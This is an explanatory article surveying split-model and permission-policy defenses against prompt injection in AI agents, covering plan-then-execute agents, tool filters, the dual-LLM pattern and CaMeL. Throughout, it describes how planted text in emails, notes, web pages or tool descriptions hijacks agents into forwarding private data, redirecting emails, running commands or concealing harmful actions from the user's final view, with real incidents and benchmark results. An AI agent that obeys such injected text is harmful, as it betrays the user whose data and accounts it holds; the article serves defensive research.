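# Split-model defenses and generated permission policies for AI agents

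## How agents are hijacked, and two ways to limit the damage

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a request by calling tools in several steps. It may search a mailbox, open a file, send a message or make a payment, choosing each step based on the last. Much of what it reads is untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than the user or the developer could have written, such as emails, web pages and shared files. A prompt injection is text in such content that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

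Since 2023, researchers have published two families of designs meant to limit the harm from a successful injection. One splits the agent into two or more parts so that the model that takes actions is kept away from the attacker's text. The other keeps the agent in one piece and restricts it with permissions that a model writes anew for each request.

### The loop and its single input

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. The developer's software first gives the model a single text containing the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as an email tool with a recipient and a body. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result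 to the text. The model then rereads the whole text and produces the next call, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

The user's request and a stranger's email end up in the same input. Language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). Developers put tags around each part to mark who wrote it, but models seem to follow the tags only loosely. Willison (2026) reports experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the style of a passage affected models more than its tag did. Rewording attack passages to look less like privileged text, without changing their meaning, reduced average attack success from 61% to 10%.

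The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Applications can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed values to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent safeguard.

Telling an agent to ignore every instruction it encounters would not work, because it needs some of them. Tool documentation is useful only if it changes the model's behavior, and an agent summarizing a bug report may rightly follow a pointer to a second report. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish injections from useful guidance by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have trouble determining where the text came from.

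### One request through an unprotected agent

Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for; his address is in the meeting notes." The notes are a shared file. An agent with no defenses might proceed as follows.

1. The model calls the file tool to read the meeting notes.
2. The software returns the notes, which give Bob's address and the name of the document he wanted.
3. The model calls the file tool again to fetch that document.
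4. The model calls the email tool, with Bob's address as the recipient and the document as the attachment.
5. The model reports to the user that Bob has his document.

Everything from the third step on depends on what the notes say. Someone who can edit them can therefore change two things.

One target is the control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order. Text planted in the notes could make the model search the mailbox for password resets and forward them to an outsider, even though the user's request called for neither action.

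The other is the data flow, meaning which values pass from one tool call into the arguments of another. The attacker leaves the sequence of calls alone and replaces Bob's address with another, or names the payroll file as the document Bob wanted. The agent then makes the right calls with the wrong recipient or document. This attack doesn't need an instruction aimed at the model, because a false address in the notes is enough and would mislead a careful human assistant too.

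A user may never find out that an agent was hijacked. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that people tend to look only at an agent's final response. They therefore built a public competition in which contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep all trace of it out of that response. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, which real attackers seldom do, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. Newer versions of these models have since been released.

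Attacks do happen outside the laboratory, but those on the public web are mostly crude. Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion web pages each and found pranks, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. By August, Underhill was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Established companies have also injected prompts. Alibaba Cloud said in December that it would stop sending agents prompts that sought local data, a practice it described as an anti-abuse measure, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

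A single attack can be serious. Willison describes an email that hijacked the Superhuman mail assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent messages, the assistant sent the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's online form. Superhuman fixed the flaw. The makers of the coding tool Cline used an agent to sort incoming bug reports, and a researcher showed that a report's title could make the agent run commands. The agent had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions, but it shared stored files with the process that did. An anonymous attacker later published an unauthorized release of Cline.

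### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The agent in the Bob example is what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program that holds authority from one party and misuses it at the prompting of another who lacks it. The attacker cannot log in to the user's mailbox, but the agent can, so the mail server receives a valid login and a well-formed request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point for companies, noting that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone authorized there.

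The traditional remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. For Bob's document, that means permission to read the notes, read one file and send one email to one person. The unprotected agent instead has access to the whole mailbox and every file throughout the task.

The rule is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's needs depend on what the user has just asked for. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have no other access to the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same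 issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by then it has read text that strangers may have written. Starting again with an empty context is safe but discards what the agent has learned.

### Hardening the model, or limiting what it can do

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, group defenses by whether they apply to the model, the user, or the system around the model. Model-level defenses train or prompt the model to ignore injected instructions. User-level defenses require a person to approve risky actions, but people approve too many of them. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command placed among routine ones.

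Beurer-Kellner and colleagues classify attack detectors as system-level defenses, though heuristic ones. For the designs discussed here, it matters more whether a defense depends on a model's judgment. Training, prompting and detection all work only if a model judges text correctly. Other system-level defenses enforce limits in ordinary software, whatever the model concludes.

The first group has improved a lot. Willison cites a test commissioned by Anthropic in which all 720 injection attempts failed against three of the company's 2026 models. The models ran in Anthropic's coding agent, and a second model screened their actions. That same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the same setup that he says works 80% of the time. It was not strictly a prompt injection, because it relied on a malicious file rather than on instructions the model obeyed, but the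 screening let it through. More training data does not always help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

A high success rate is also less reassuring in security than elsewhere. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a check that refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time. Ordinary users would rarely encounter the remaining 1%, but an attacker can search for it. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says indirect prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone.

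Defenses in the second group are designed on the assumption that the injection works. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. A model without an email tool, for example, cannot send email even if it follows the instructions injected into the notes. The limit has to be strict enough to prevent the harm, so a rule that lets the agent email anyone would not protect Bob. But each limit also blocks some legitimate task that requires the forbidden action.

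The first family of such defenses, in its basic form, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans or chooses the tool calls and never sees untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content but cannot call tools. For Bob's document, the privileged model would arrange for someone's address to be copied from the notes into an email without reading the notes. Plan-then-execute agents, the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL all use some form of separation to keep untrusted content away from the planning, and IsolateGPT separates apps from one another. An injection then cannot reach the model that sets the control flow, though in some designs it can still reach the data flow.

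The second family lets one model read everything and call the tools, but checks each call before it runs. A policy model reads the user's request and writes a generated policy, a set of rules on tool calls for that request alone. The policy model may also see trusted context, such as information the developer has vouched for. An enforcer, which is ordinary software, then compares every tool call with the policy and refuses those that break it. For Bob's document, the policy might allow reading files and sending one email inside the company. Conseca and Progent work this way. The approach tries to supply the task-specific permissions that no developer could write in advance, and its success depends on how well a model can guess them from a short and often vague request.

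### The shared threat model and the usual tests

A threat model specifies whom a defense trusts and what the attacker can do. Most work on these designs assumes that the user and the developer are honest and that the attacker controls some of the content the agent reads. For example, in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the attacker controlled a fixed part of a single email, file or web page. This assumption excludes malicious users and honest users who paste an attacker's text into their requests. IsolateGPT places less trust in third-party apps than the other designs do.

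Researchers most often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2024. It simulates four settings with working tools and made-up data. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting and plants the attack where the agent will read it.

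| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In 17% of the original cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attacker's, so withholding unneeded tools cannot stop those attacks.

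Scoring uses fixed program checks. After each run, code inspects the state of the simulated world to see, say, whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. The checks yield three numbers:

- Utility without an attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes.
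- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is reached.

None of these measures means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Weak models can also look safe. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The rate also depends on how much of the text the agent reads is under the attacker's control. In the Slack setting, where that share is large, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time.

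A low attack success rate on AgentDojo can make a defense look stronger than it is, because attacks written before the defense existed weren't designed to get around it. Debenedetti and colleagues designed the benchmark so that others could add attacks aimed at a particular defense, but many evaluations use the stock ones. AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly short. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer, require the agent to replan as it works, and include third-party instructions that it ought to follow. Such tasks should be hard for any design that fixes its plan or permissions at the start.

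*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in ten scenarios, including finance and autonomous driving, with over 400 tools. Its attackers can plant text in tool results, as AgentDojo's can, but they can also tamper with the user's prompt, the developer's instructions or the agent's stored memory, and add their own tools. The highest average attack success rate was 84.30%, on models from 2024 or earlier.

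## Plan-then-execute agents: fixing the list of actions first

The simplest way to split an agent is by time. In a plan-then-execute agent, a model reads the user's request and commits to a list of tool calls before the agent opens any emails, files or web pages. Their contents can affect the arguments of those calls, but the surrounding software refuses any call that isn't on the list.

### Two calls for John Doe

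Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain the pattern with an assistant that can read and write a user's email and calendar. The user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe." The agent then works in four steps:

1. The model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but not the calendar.
2. It commits to two calls, `calendar.read(today)` and `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`. The blank is the body of the email, which depends on what is in the calendar.
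3. The software makes the first call and returns the day's appointments.
4. The model writes the body from those appointments, and the software sends the email.

Suppose a stranger has sent the user a meeting invitation containing a prompt injection. The model reads it at step 4 and may well follow it. But a mailbox search isn't on the list, so the injection can't start one. It can't redirect the email either, because the address went into the plan before the agent opened the calendar. It can still change the email's body, so John Doe might receive a false schedule, or a request to approve a payment that appears to come from the user.

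The address is safe only because the planning model had it from the start. In the earlier example, Bob's address was in the meeting notes, so the plan would have to leave the recipient blank as well, and someone who edited the notes could still get the document. Plan-then-execute protects the control flow, but it protects the data flow only where the plan already contains the value.

An injection can do harm using only the calls in a fixed plan, even when the plan is short and the calls look harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan uses only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In another of their examples, a user wants to answer an email with information from recent messages. Hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up additional sensitive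 material and conceal it in the reply.

How well this defense works also depends on what carries out the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a practical guide, calls the model that writes the plan the planner and the component that carries it out the executor. The executor can be plain code, a small model, or a complete agent that handles each step in a loop of its own. A complete agent weakens the defense because it chooses calls within a step after reading untrusted content. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a fixed high-level plan doesn't keep injections out of a web agent if a model works out each step from the live page. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend having the planner name one tool per step and giving the executor only that tool, so that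 an agent adding up a bill with a calculator has no access to email during that step.

### The tool filter

A looser version of the idea, such as AgentDojo's tool filter, fixes only which tools the agent may use. Before the agent reads any data, a model takes the request and the list of tools and selects those the task needs. Software removes the rest. The agent then runs in its ordinary loop and can use the remaining tools in any order, any number of times and with any arguments. For the John Doe request, the filter would keep the calendar reader and the email sender, so instructions injected into an invitation could still make the agent email the schedule to anyone.

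The filter still did well in its first test, in which Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found that it cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. In many of the benchmark's cases, the user's task only requires reading data while the attack requires sending something, so removing the sending tool is enough. The filter can't stop attacks in the 17% of cases where the tools needed for the task are also sufficient for the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues also point out a weakness that the benchmark didn't cover. If a user gives the same agent several tasks in a row, an injection read during one task can instruct the agent to wait until a later task makes the necessary tool available.

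The filter did less well in a later test on AgentDojo, reported in *PromptArmor* (2025). It cut attack success from 54.53% with no defense to 0.79%, but it also cut utility under attack from 64.27% to 18.80%, most likely because the model left out tools that the users' tasks needed.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, compared the filter with their own system, which restricts arguments as well as tool names. On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, the filter lost more utility and let more attacks through. They say this is because the filter can only keep or remove a whole tool. For example, the agent needs a payment tool to pay the user's bill, but if the filter keeps that tool, the agent can pay anyone. A rule restricting the recipient could allow the bill payment and block a transfer to the attacker. The comparison comes from the competing system's designers, but their explanation follows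 from how the filter works.

Arguments are hard to check because two models may write the same one differently. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a separate planner that sees only the request and the tool definitions and produces a set of expected calls, while the agent runs as usual. The system blocks any tool outside that set. If the tool is expected but its arguments don't match, the call goes to a second check, since the planner may have written "last_week" where the agent wrote "lastweek." The second check considers the reasoning the agent gave before the call. The agent may have read an attacker's text by then, so this check is weaker than the first.

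### What the planner has to trust

A fixed plan protects the user only if nobody has tampered with what the planner reads. That includes the user's request, so a fixed plan doesn't stop injections in text the user has pasted there.

The planner also reads the tool descriptions before it writes the plan, so an attacker who can edit one may be able to influence the list of calls. This risk is small if the developer wrote all the tools, but larger if the agent uses tools from strangers. *SPA* (2026) describes a design called ACE that plans with abstract tools, such as a generic email sender. A separate stage then matches each abstract tool to an installed one, and ACE verifies the resulting plan before running it.

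Piet and colleagues raise a related problem for websites, most of which don't offer a full set of documented tools. If a developer had a model explore a site and write the tools, the model would read reviews and comments from strangers, and an injection there could end up in the code. For example, a function labeled as fetching reviews might also send data to an attacker. The flaw would affect every later plan that used the function, even if the planner never saw a web page. Piet and colleagues therefore want people to write such tools by hand or validate them before any planner relies on them.

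The planner can also make mistakes without any attacker, and an executor that follows the plan faithfully will carry them out. Because the whole plan exists before the agent acts, someone can inspect it first. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an expert approve the plan for high-risk work. They also cite research in which users who took part in planning were sometimes persuaded by the model's confident errors, so approval doesn't guarantee that a plan is sound.

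### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Some requests don't contain enough information for a complete plan. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week." At the start, the agent can plan only the search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. A planner could not have listed the necessary tool calls in advance, and one that allowed for every possible to-do item would have to permit nearly every action.

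*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) gives other examples, including researching a topic to write a survey, and investigating an outage and fixing whatever is broken. The same problem can arise in database work. An agent that answers questions from a database often checks its first results to decide whether it needs another query, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it can't do this if the planning model can't see the results.

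*ActGuard* (2026) starts from the view that a complete sequence of actions is hard to predict, so it doesn't use a full plan. At each step, the agent predicts which tools might come next, and an auditor compares its next call with that prediction. The prediction doesn't forbid any call by itself. This keeps the agent flexible, but the agent makes later predictions after reading earlier tool results, so they aren't independent of those results, as a plan made beforehand would be.

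It is still unclear how many tasks fall outside the pattern. Piet and colleagues had six annotators examine all 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. The annotators judged that a planner could fix the control flow of every task in advance, and that 81% needed no model once the plan was running. These are judgments about what is possible, and they assume a complete set of trusted tools for each site. The forum's own programming interface, for example, supports only 33% of its 129 tasks.

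Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, then built such an agent, called Baya. They wrote the missing tools by hand for four of the sites. Baya averaged 77.8% utility on 581 tasks, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent with the same tool documentation and a browser, and 55.1% for one with only a browser. So fixing the actions first need not make an agent less useful, at least on clearly specified tasks. Chow and colleagues excluded tasks with vague goals. Baya was slower, taking about 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent with documentation and a browser.

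The form of the plan made a large difference. Baya writes its plan as a program, as CaMeL does. An earlier version produced a structured list of calls, with their arguments, order and conditions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the list version averaged 66.9% across the four sites, and the program version averaged 82.4%. The gap was widest on the two shopping sites, where tasks often involve sorting and filtering many records.

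In a separate security test on two of the sites, no injection moved Baya toward an attacker's goal. The ordinary agents took at least one step toward it in 16.2% and 25.5% of cases, but attackers seldom reached the goal itself, succeeding at most 5.6% of the time for any combination of model and site. The test didn't cover attacks that change only the outcome of a planned task, such as tricking an agent into buying a counterfeit product. Chow and colleagues don't aim to prevent those attacks with Baya.

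### Replanning

A plan can fail for ordinary reasons. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "furnture." An agent with a fixed plan may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, while an ordinary agent would notice the empty result and try again. Tools can also break or return data in an unexpected form. Developers therefore want a way to revise the plan partway through. On well-defined data tasks, *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that agents that planned everything first and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as agents that planned one step at a time, while processing less text.

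Del Rosario and colleagues describe the usual method. After each step, a model receives the user's goal, the original plan, and the steps so far with their results. It then decides whether to continue, write a new plan or finish. They recommend this loop to make agents more resilient.

The replanning loop also restores much of the attacker's influence that the fixed plan removed, because the planner now reads a history of tool results, which may contain injections. In the John Doe example, the planner would see the stranger's invitation after the first call and could then add a mailbox search or a second email. An agent that replans this way after every step is close to the unprotected loop. Restricting the executor to one tool per step doesn't prevent this, because the new plan determines which tool each step receives.

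Safer ways to recover limit what information about a failure reaches the planner. One is to write alternatives into the original plan. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest branches such as trying a second tool if the first fails. Untrusted content may then influence which branch runs, but it can't add a new one. This works only for failures anticipated in that plan.

Baya can replan up to three times, using its previous program and a restricted error message. The message may report an invalid search filter or a missing quantity, but it must not contain anything stored on the website, such as a product description or a username. Chow and colleagues rely on the website tools to keep such text out. A tool that copied an attacker's words into an error message would break the protection, but their threat model excludes that case.

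Other designs restrict changes to the plan. *Kaer* (2026) is a system for several cooperating agents. Its coordinator repairs a failed plan using only seven fixed operations and sets each agent's permissions from the accepted plan. According to *SPA*, a design called f-secure plans one step at a time but never returns untrusted results to its planner. But f-secure doesn't check the arguments of every call, so those results can still affect a step the planner has already written.

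Piet and colleagues would let an agent stop and report the error, or replan using an error code and a clarification from the user. As a last resort, the agent could switch to the ordinary loop if the user explicitly consents, but with fewer privileges, such as read-only tools.

Error messages don't help with Alice's to-do list, because nothing has gone wrong. The agent finds the email as planned, and the missing instructions are in the email itself. For such cases, Chow and colleagues propose handing control back to the user, who can read what the agent found and make a new request. This interrupts the task, but the new instructions then come from the user.

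## The dual-LLM pattern: one model acts, another reads

A plan-then-execute agent plans before it reads, but the same model may still do both. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed using a separate model for each.

Willison wanted a personal assistant that could, for example, add the action items from a colleague's latest email to his to-do list. Nobody knew how to make a model reliably ignore injected instructions, so he asked how much of such an assistant developers could safely build anyway. He started with rules for any model that reads untrusted content. It must have no tools that an attacker could abuse. If it also handles private data, it must not produce links or images, because an image's web address can carry that data to an attacker's server when the image loads. An assistant that followed these rules could do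 very little, so Willison used two models and applied the rules to only one.

### Two models and a controller

The privileged model chooses the tool calls, while the quarantined model only reads untrusted content and returns text. Willison assumes that an injection could take over the quarantined model at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, exchanges messages with the user, runs the tool calls and passes work to each model.

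The pattern depends on keeping the quarantined model's free text away from the privileged model. The controller therefore stores each piece of untrusted text in a symbolic variable, such as `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can then specify where the text should go without seeing it.

Willison's example is a request to summarize the user's latest email.

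| Step | New to the privileged model | New to the quarantined model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for a summary, and the controller passes on the request. | The request | Nothing |
| 2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. | The name `$VAR1` | Nothing |
| 3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and runs the quarantined model. | Nothing | The instruction to summarize, and the whole email |
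| 4. The quarantined model writes a summary. The controller stores it as `$VAR2` and reports that it is ready. | The name `$VAR2` | Its own summary |
| 5. The privileged model asks the controller to show the user a message containing `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the summary. | Nothing | Nothing |

The controller handles all the text but only copies it, so instructions in an email don't affect the controller. Suppose an email tells AI assistants to delete the user's mailbox. This may change what the quarantined model writes, but that model has no delete tool, so the most it can do is produce a bad summary. The controller shows the summary to the user and never passes it to the model that can delete email.

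The privileged model in this example chooses its calls one at a time, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. It learns that a step has finished, but not what the step found. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with making a complete plan at the start, using agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent was based on Microsoft's FIDES, which calls the planner again after every step but hides the results from it. The other was based on CaMeL, which plans once. On the same 60 tasks, the FIDES version completed 33.3% at the first attempt and the CaMeL version 41.7%, though they were almost equal when each had five attempts. The FIDES version processed much more text because every call to the planner repeated the whole history. Foerster and colleagues put its overhead at 29.6 times the text that an undefended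 agent processes, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version.

### Answers that software can check

Willison allows one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer exactly matches one of them and then pass it to the privileged model. An attacker can still influence which category the model chooses, but can't add any text to it.

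Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a variant called LLM map-reduce, named after a method of dividing a computation among many machines. In their example, a user wants an agent to find this month's invoices in a set of files and email them to the accounting department. In the map step, a separate model without tools reads each file and answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice. In the reduce step, the agent gathers the files marked yes, and another model writes and sends the email.

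A malicious file can make the model that reads it answer yes, which sends the file to accounting's inbox. But an attacker who can plant files could do the same with a fake invoice. The injection can't affect how the agent treats any other file, because no model in the map step reads two files together.

The reduce step can be a calculation that a few false answers won't distort much. If it uses a model with tools instead, software has to check the answers first, for instance by confirming that each one is a number.

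The same method can rank job applicants. One model per résumé fills in a fixed form, with entries such as years of experience, and the agent picks the top candidates. An applicant could hide instructions that improve their own entries, but those instructions couldn't damage anyone else's. Summarizing the best candidates is harder, because a summary is free text. For that, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have the privileged model write sentences with blanks. A program then fills the blanks with values that quarantined models extract from the résumés. Hidden instructions can't change the wording around the blanks, though a value such as years of experience may still be false.

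Someone has to choose the categories in advance. In another of their examples, an agent reduces product reviews to fixed points such as "good price" and "easy to use." A warning that a toaster catches fire would be lost unless safety were one of those points.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) criticizes the dual-LLM pattern and its successors for returning no context from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Willison's exception allows some context to return, but only as answers to questions the developer or the privileged model thought to ask.

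### A wrong address for Bob

Checking the form of an answer doesn't establish that it is true. Consider again the request to send Bob a document, when his address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. A dual-LLM agent would proceed as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the notes, and the controller stores them as `$VAR1`.
2. The quarantined model finds Bob's address in `$VAR1`, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`.
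3. The quarantined model finds the document's name, and the controller stores it as `$VAR3`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the document named in `$VAR3` and email it to `$VAR2`.

If someone has planted an injection in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address at step 2, and the controller then sends the document to the attacker. A format check wouldn't help, because the attacker's address is a valid email address. The privileged model can't notice the substitution either, because the separation that protects it from injections also hides the address from it.

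Google DeepMind researchers pointed out this flaw in their 2025 paper on CaMeL, a system that fixes it by labeling values with their origin. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted the criticism and said the flaw was new to him.

Private data can escape in the same way, inside a value the agent would have sent anyway. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) demonstrates this with computer-checked proofs. It compares an agent under attack with an otherwise identical agent whose model never follows injected instructions. The attacked agent is insecure if it reveals anything the other agent never would.

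In one of Dongol's cases, an agent reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and sends it to the attacker. The injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, so the plain dual-LLM design fails the test. Labels on the data stop the leak, but in this case they also block the legitimate reply, because it was based on the notes too. The risk of a leak therefore depends largely on what else the quarantined model receives with the attacker's text. In Willison's example, it received a single email, so it had little else to leak.

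A false answer can also influence what the agent does next. In Foerster and colleagues' design, the planner writes a program with many branches before the agent starts. A second model then answers questions about the screen, such as whether a cookie notice is showing, and its answers determine which branch runs. They found that an attacker who controlled an advertisement on a page could get it mistaken for a cookie notice, so that the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. Attacks also got past two further defenses they tried, one that compared the screen with the page's underlying code and another that asked independent models for a second opinion. The attacker still couldn't make the agent do anything outside the planner's program, but the program already included clicking on the cookie notice.

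### An email assistant and a coding agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to several kinds of agent. Their case studies are design sketches without measurements, but they give a sense of the drawbacks of separating the two models.

One is an assistant that searches a user's email and calendar, answers questions about them and sends messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the pattern to preserve most of the assistant's uses, since it shouldn't take new instructions from emails anyway. In Willison's to-do list example, the privileged model can have the action items copied to the list as a variable without knowing what they are. It can't carry them out, though, so the assistant still couldn't fulfill the request to do everything in Alice's email, which plan-then-execute agents couldn't do either.

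The main weakness of this assistant is the text it sends. As with a plan-then-execute agent, an injection could hide sensitive details in a reply. It could also add instructions meant for the user's coworkers or their AI assistants. The privileged model would send the reply without reading it. A user who reviewed it first might catch a strange request but could miss data hidden in invisible characters.

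A coding agent is harder to split, because it reads other people's documentation and code to decide what to write. If an injection took it over, it might write insecure code, import a malicious package or leak secrets. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a formal list of available functions, in a strict format that might limit each name to 30 characters. The privileged model reads only this list, without explanations in ordinary language or usage examples.

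This protection is weaker than a symbolic variable because text that an attacker may have influenced reaches the privileged model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say only that an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion. In a June 2025 post about their paper, Willison wondered whether 30 characters might be enough for an attack, since a function's name could suggest a destructive command.

The split reduces task completion more for agents that work through a screen. Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent. The split version completed 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. These tests left out CaMeL's rules on data, so the split itself caused the loss. An ordinary agent looks at the screen before each action, while the planner in the split version has to anticipate what might appear. The planner's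 programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

The planner's quality mattered far more than the choice of screen-reading model. With three very different screen-reading models, success within five attempts on the same 60 tasks ranged only from 65.0% to 68.3%. A small model could therefore read the screen on the user's own computer, and the company that supplies the planner would never receive the private content.

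*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects to building the division into an agent's architecture at all, calling it a rigid design choice.

### Willison's doubts

Willison called the pattern "pretty bad" in the post that introduced it. He expected it to make assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The complexity worried him more, because each new feature gives developers another chance to pass untrusted text to the privileged model by mistake, and one such mistake could undo the whole defense. He also warned about chains of models in which each works on the previous one's output. An injection can make a model copy the injection into its output, so passing text through several quarantined models does not make it safer.

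Willison also saw that attackers could trick the user into doing more than pasting their text into a request. A hijacked summary might persuade the user to copy scrambled text that contains private data into a website. Separating the models can't prevent this, since the user is supposed to read the summary. Willison generally distrusts using models to detect attacks, but he thought one might be useful here for warning users, because a false alarm would do little harm.

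Google has since used part of the idea in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a checking model partly inspired by the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, so an injection can reach it. The checking model receives only a description of each action the planner proposes, and it can veto actions that don't serve the user's goal. Because the checking model reviews actions instead of choosing them, this layer of protection depends on its judgment.

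Willison came to see CaMeL as the better version of his proposal. In April 2025 he called it the first credible defense he had seen that didn't just add more AI. He was less hopeful by November, after researchers broke 12 published defenses with attacks tailored to each. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, said he didn't expect reliable defenses any time soon, and recommended a rule from Meta as the best practical advice available. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three things in any session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. A dual-LLM assistant handling Bob's document has all three. It divides them between two models, but the attacker's address still passes from one to the other inside a variable.

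In August 2026 Willison was still looking for a productive way to run agents without giving them any data or tools that could do harm.

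## CaMeL: a program for the plan and labels on the data

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") adds the check on values that the dual-LLM pattern lacks. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes the system, which was designed at Google DeepMind. CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged model write its whole plan as a program. It also gives every value in that program a capability label, which records where the value came from and who may read it.

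### From the request to a checked tool call

The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and uses them to write a program in a restricted form of Python. Willison reports that the designers chose Python because language models already write it well. The restricted form leaves out some features, such as open-ended loops, but a program can still branch, repeat a step for each item in a list, and pass the result of one tool call to another.

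Because the model writes the program before any tool has run, it needs the format of each tool's output in advance. An ordinary agent can instead call a calendar tool and see whether the result is a list or a paragraph. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL agents did reasonably well only after the tool descriptions specified the format of every result. CaMeL's designers had needed to add the same details.

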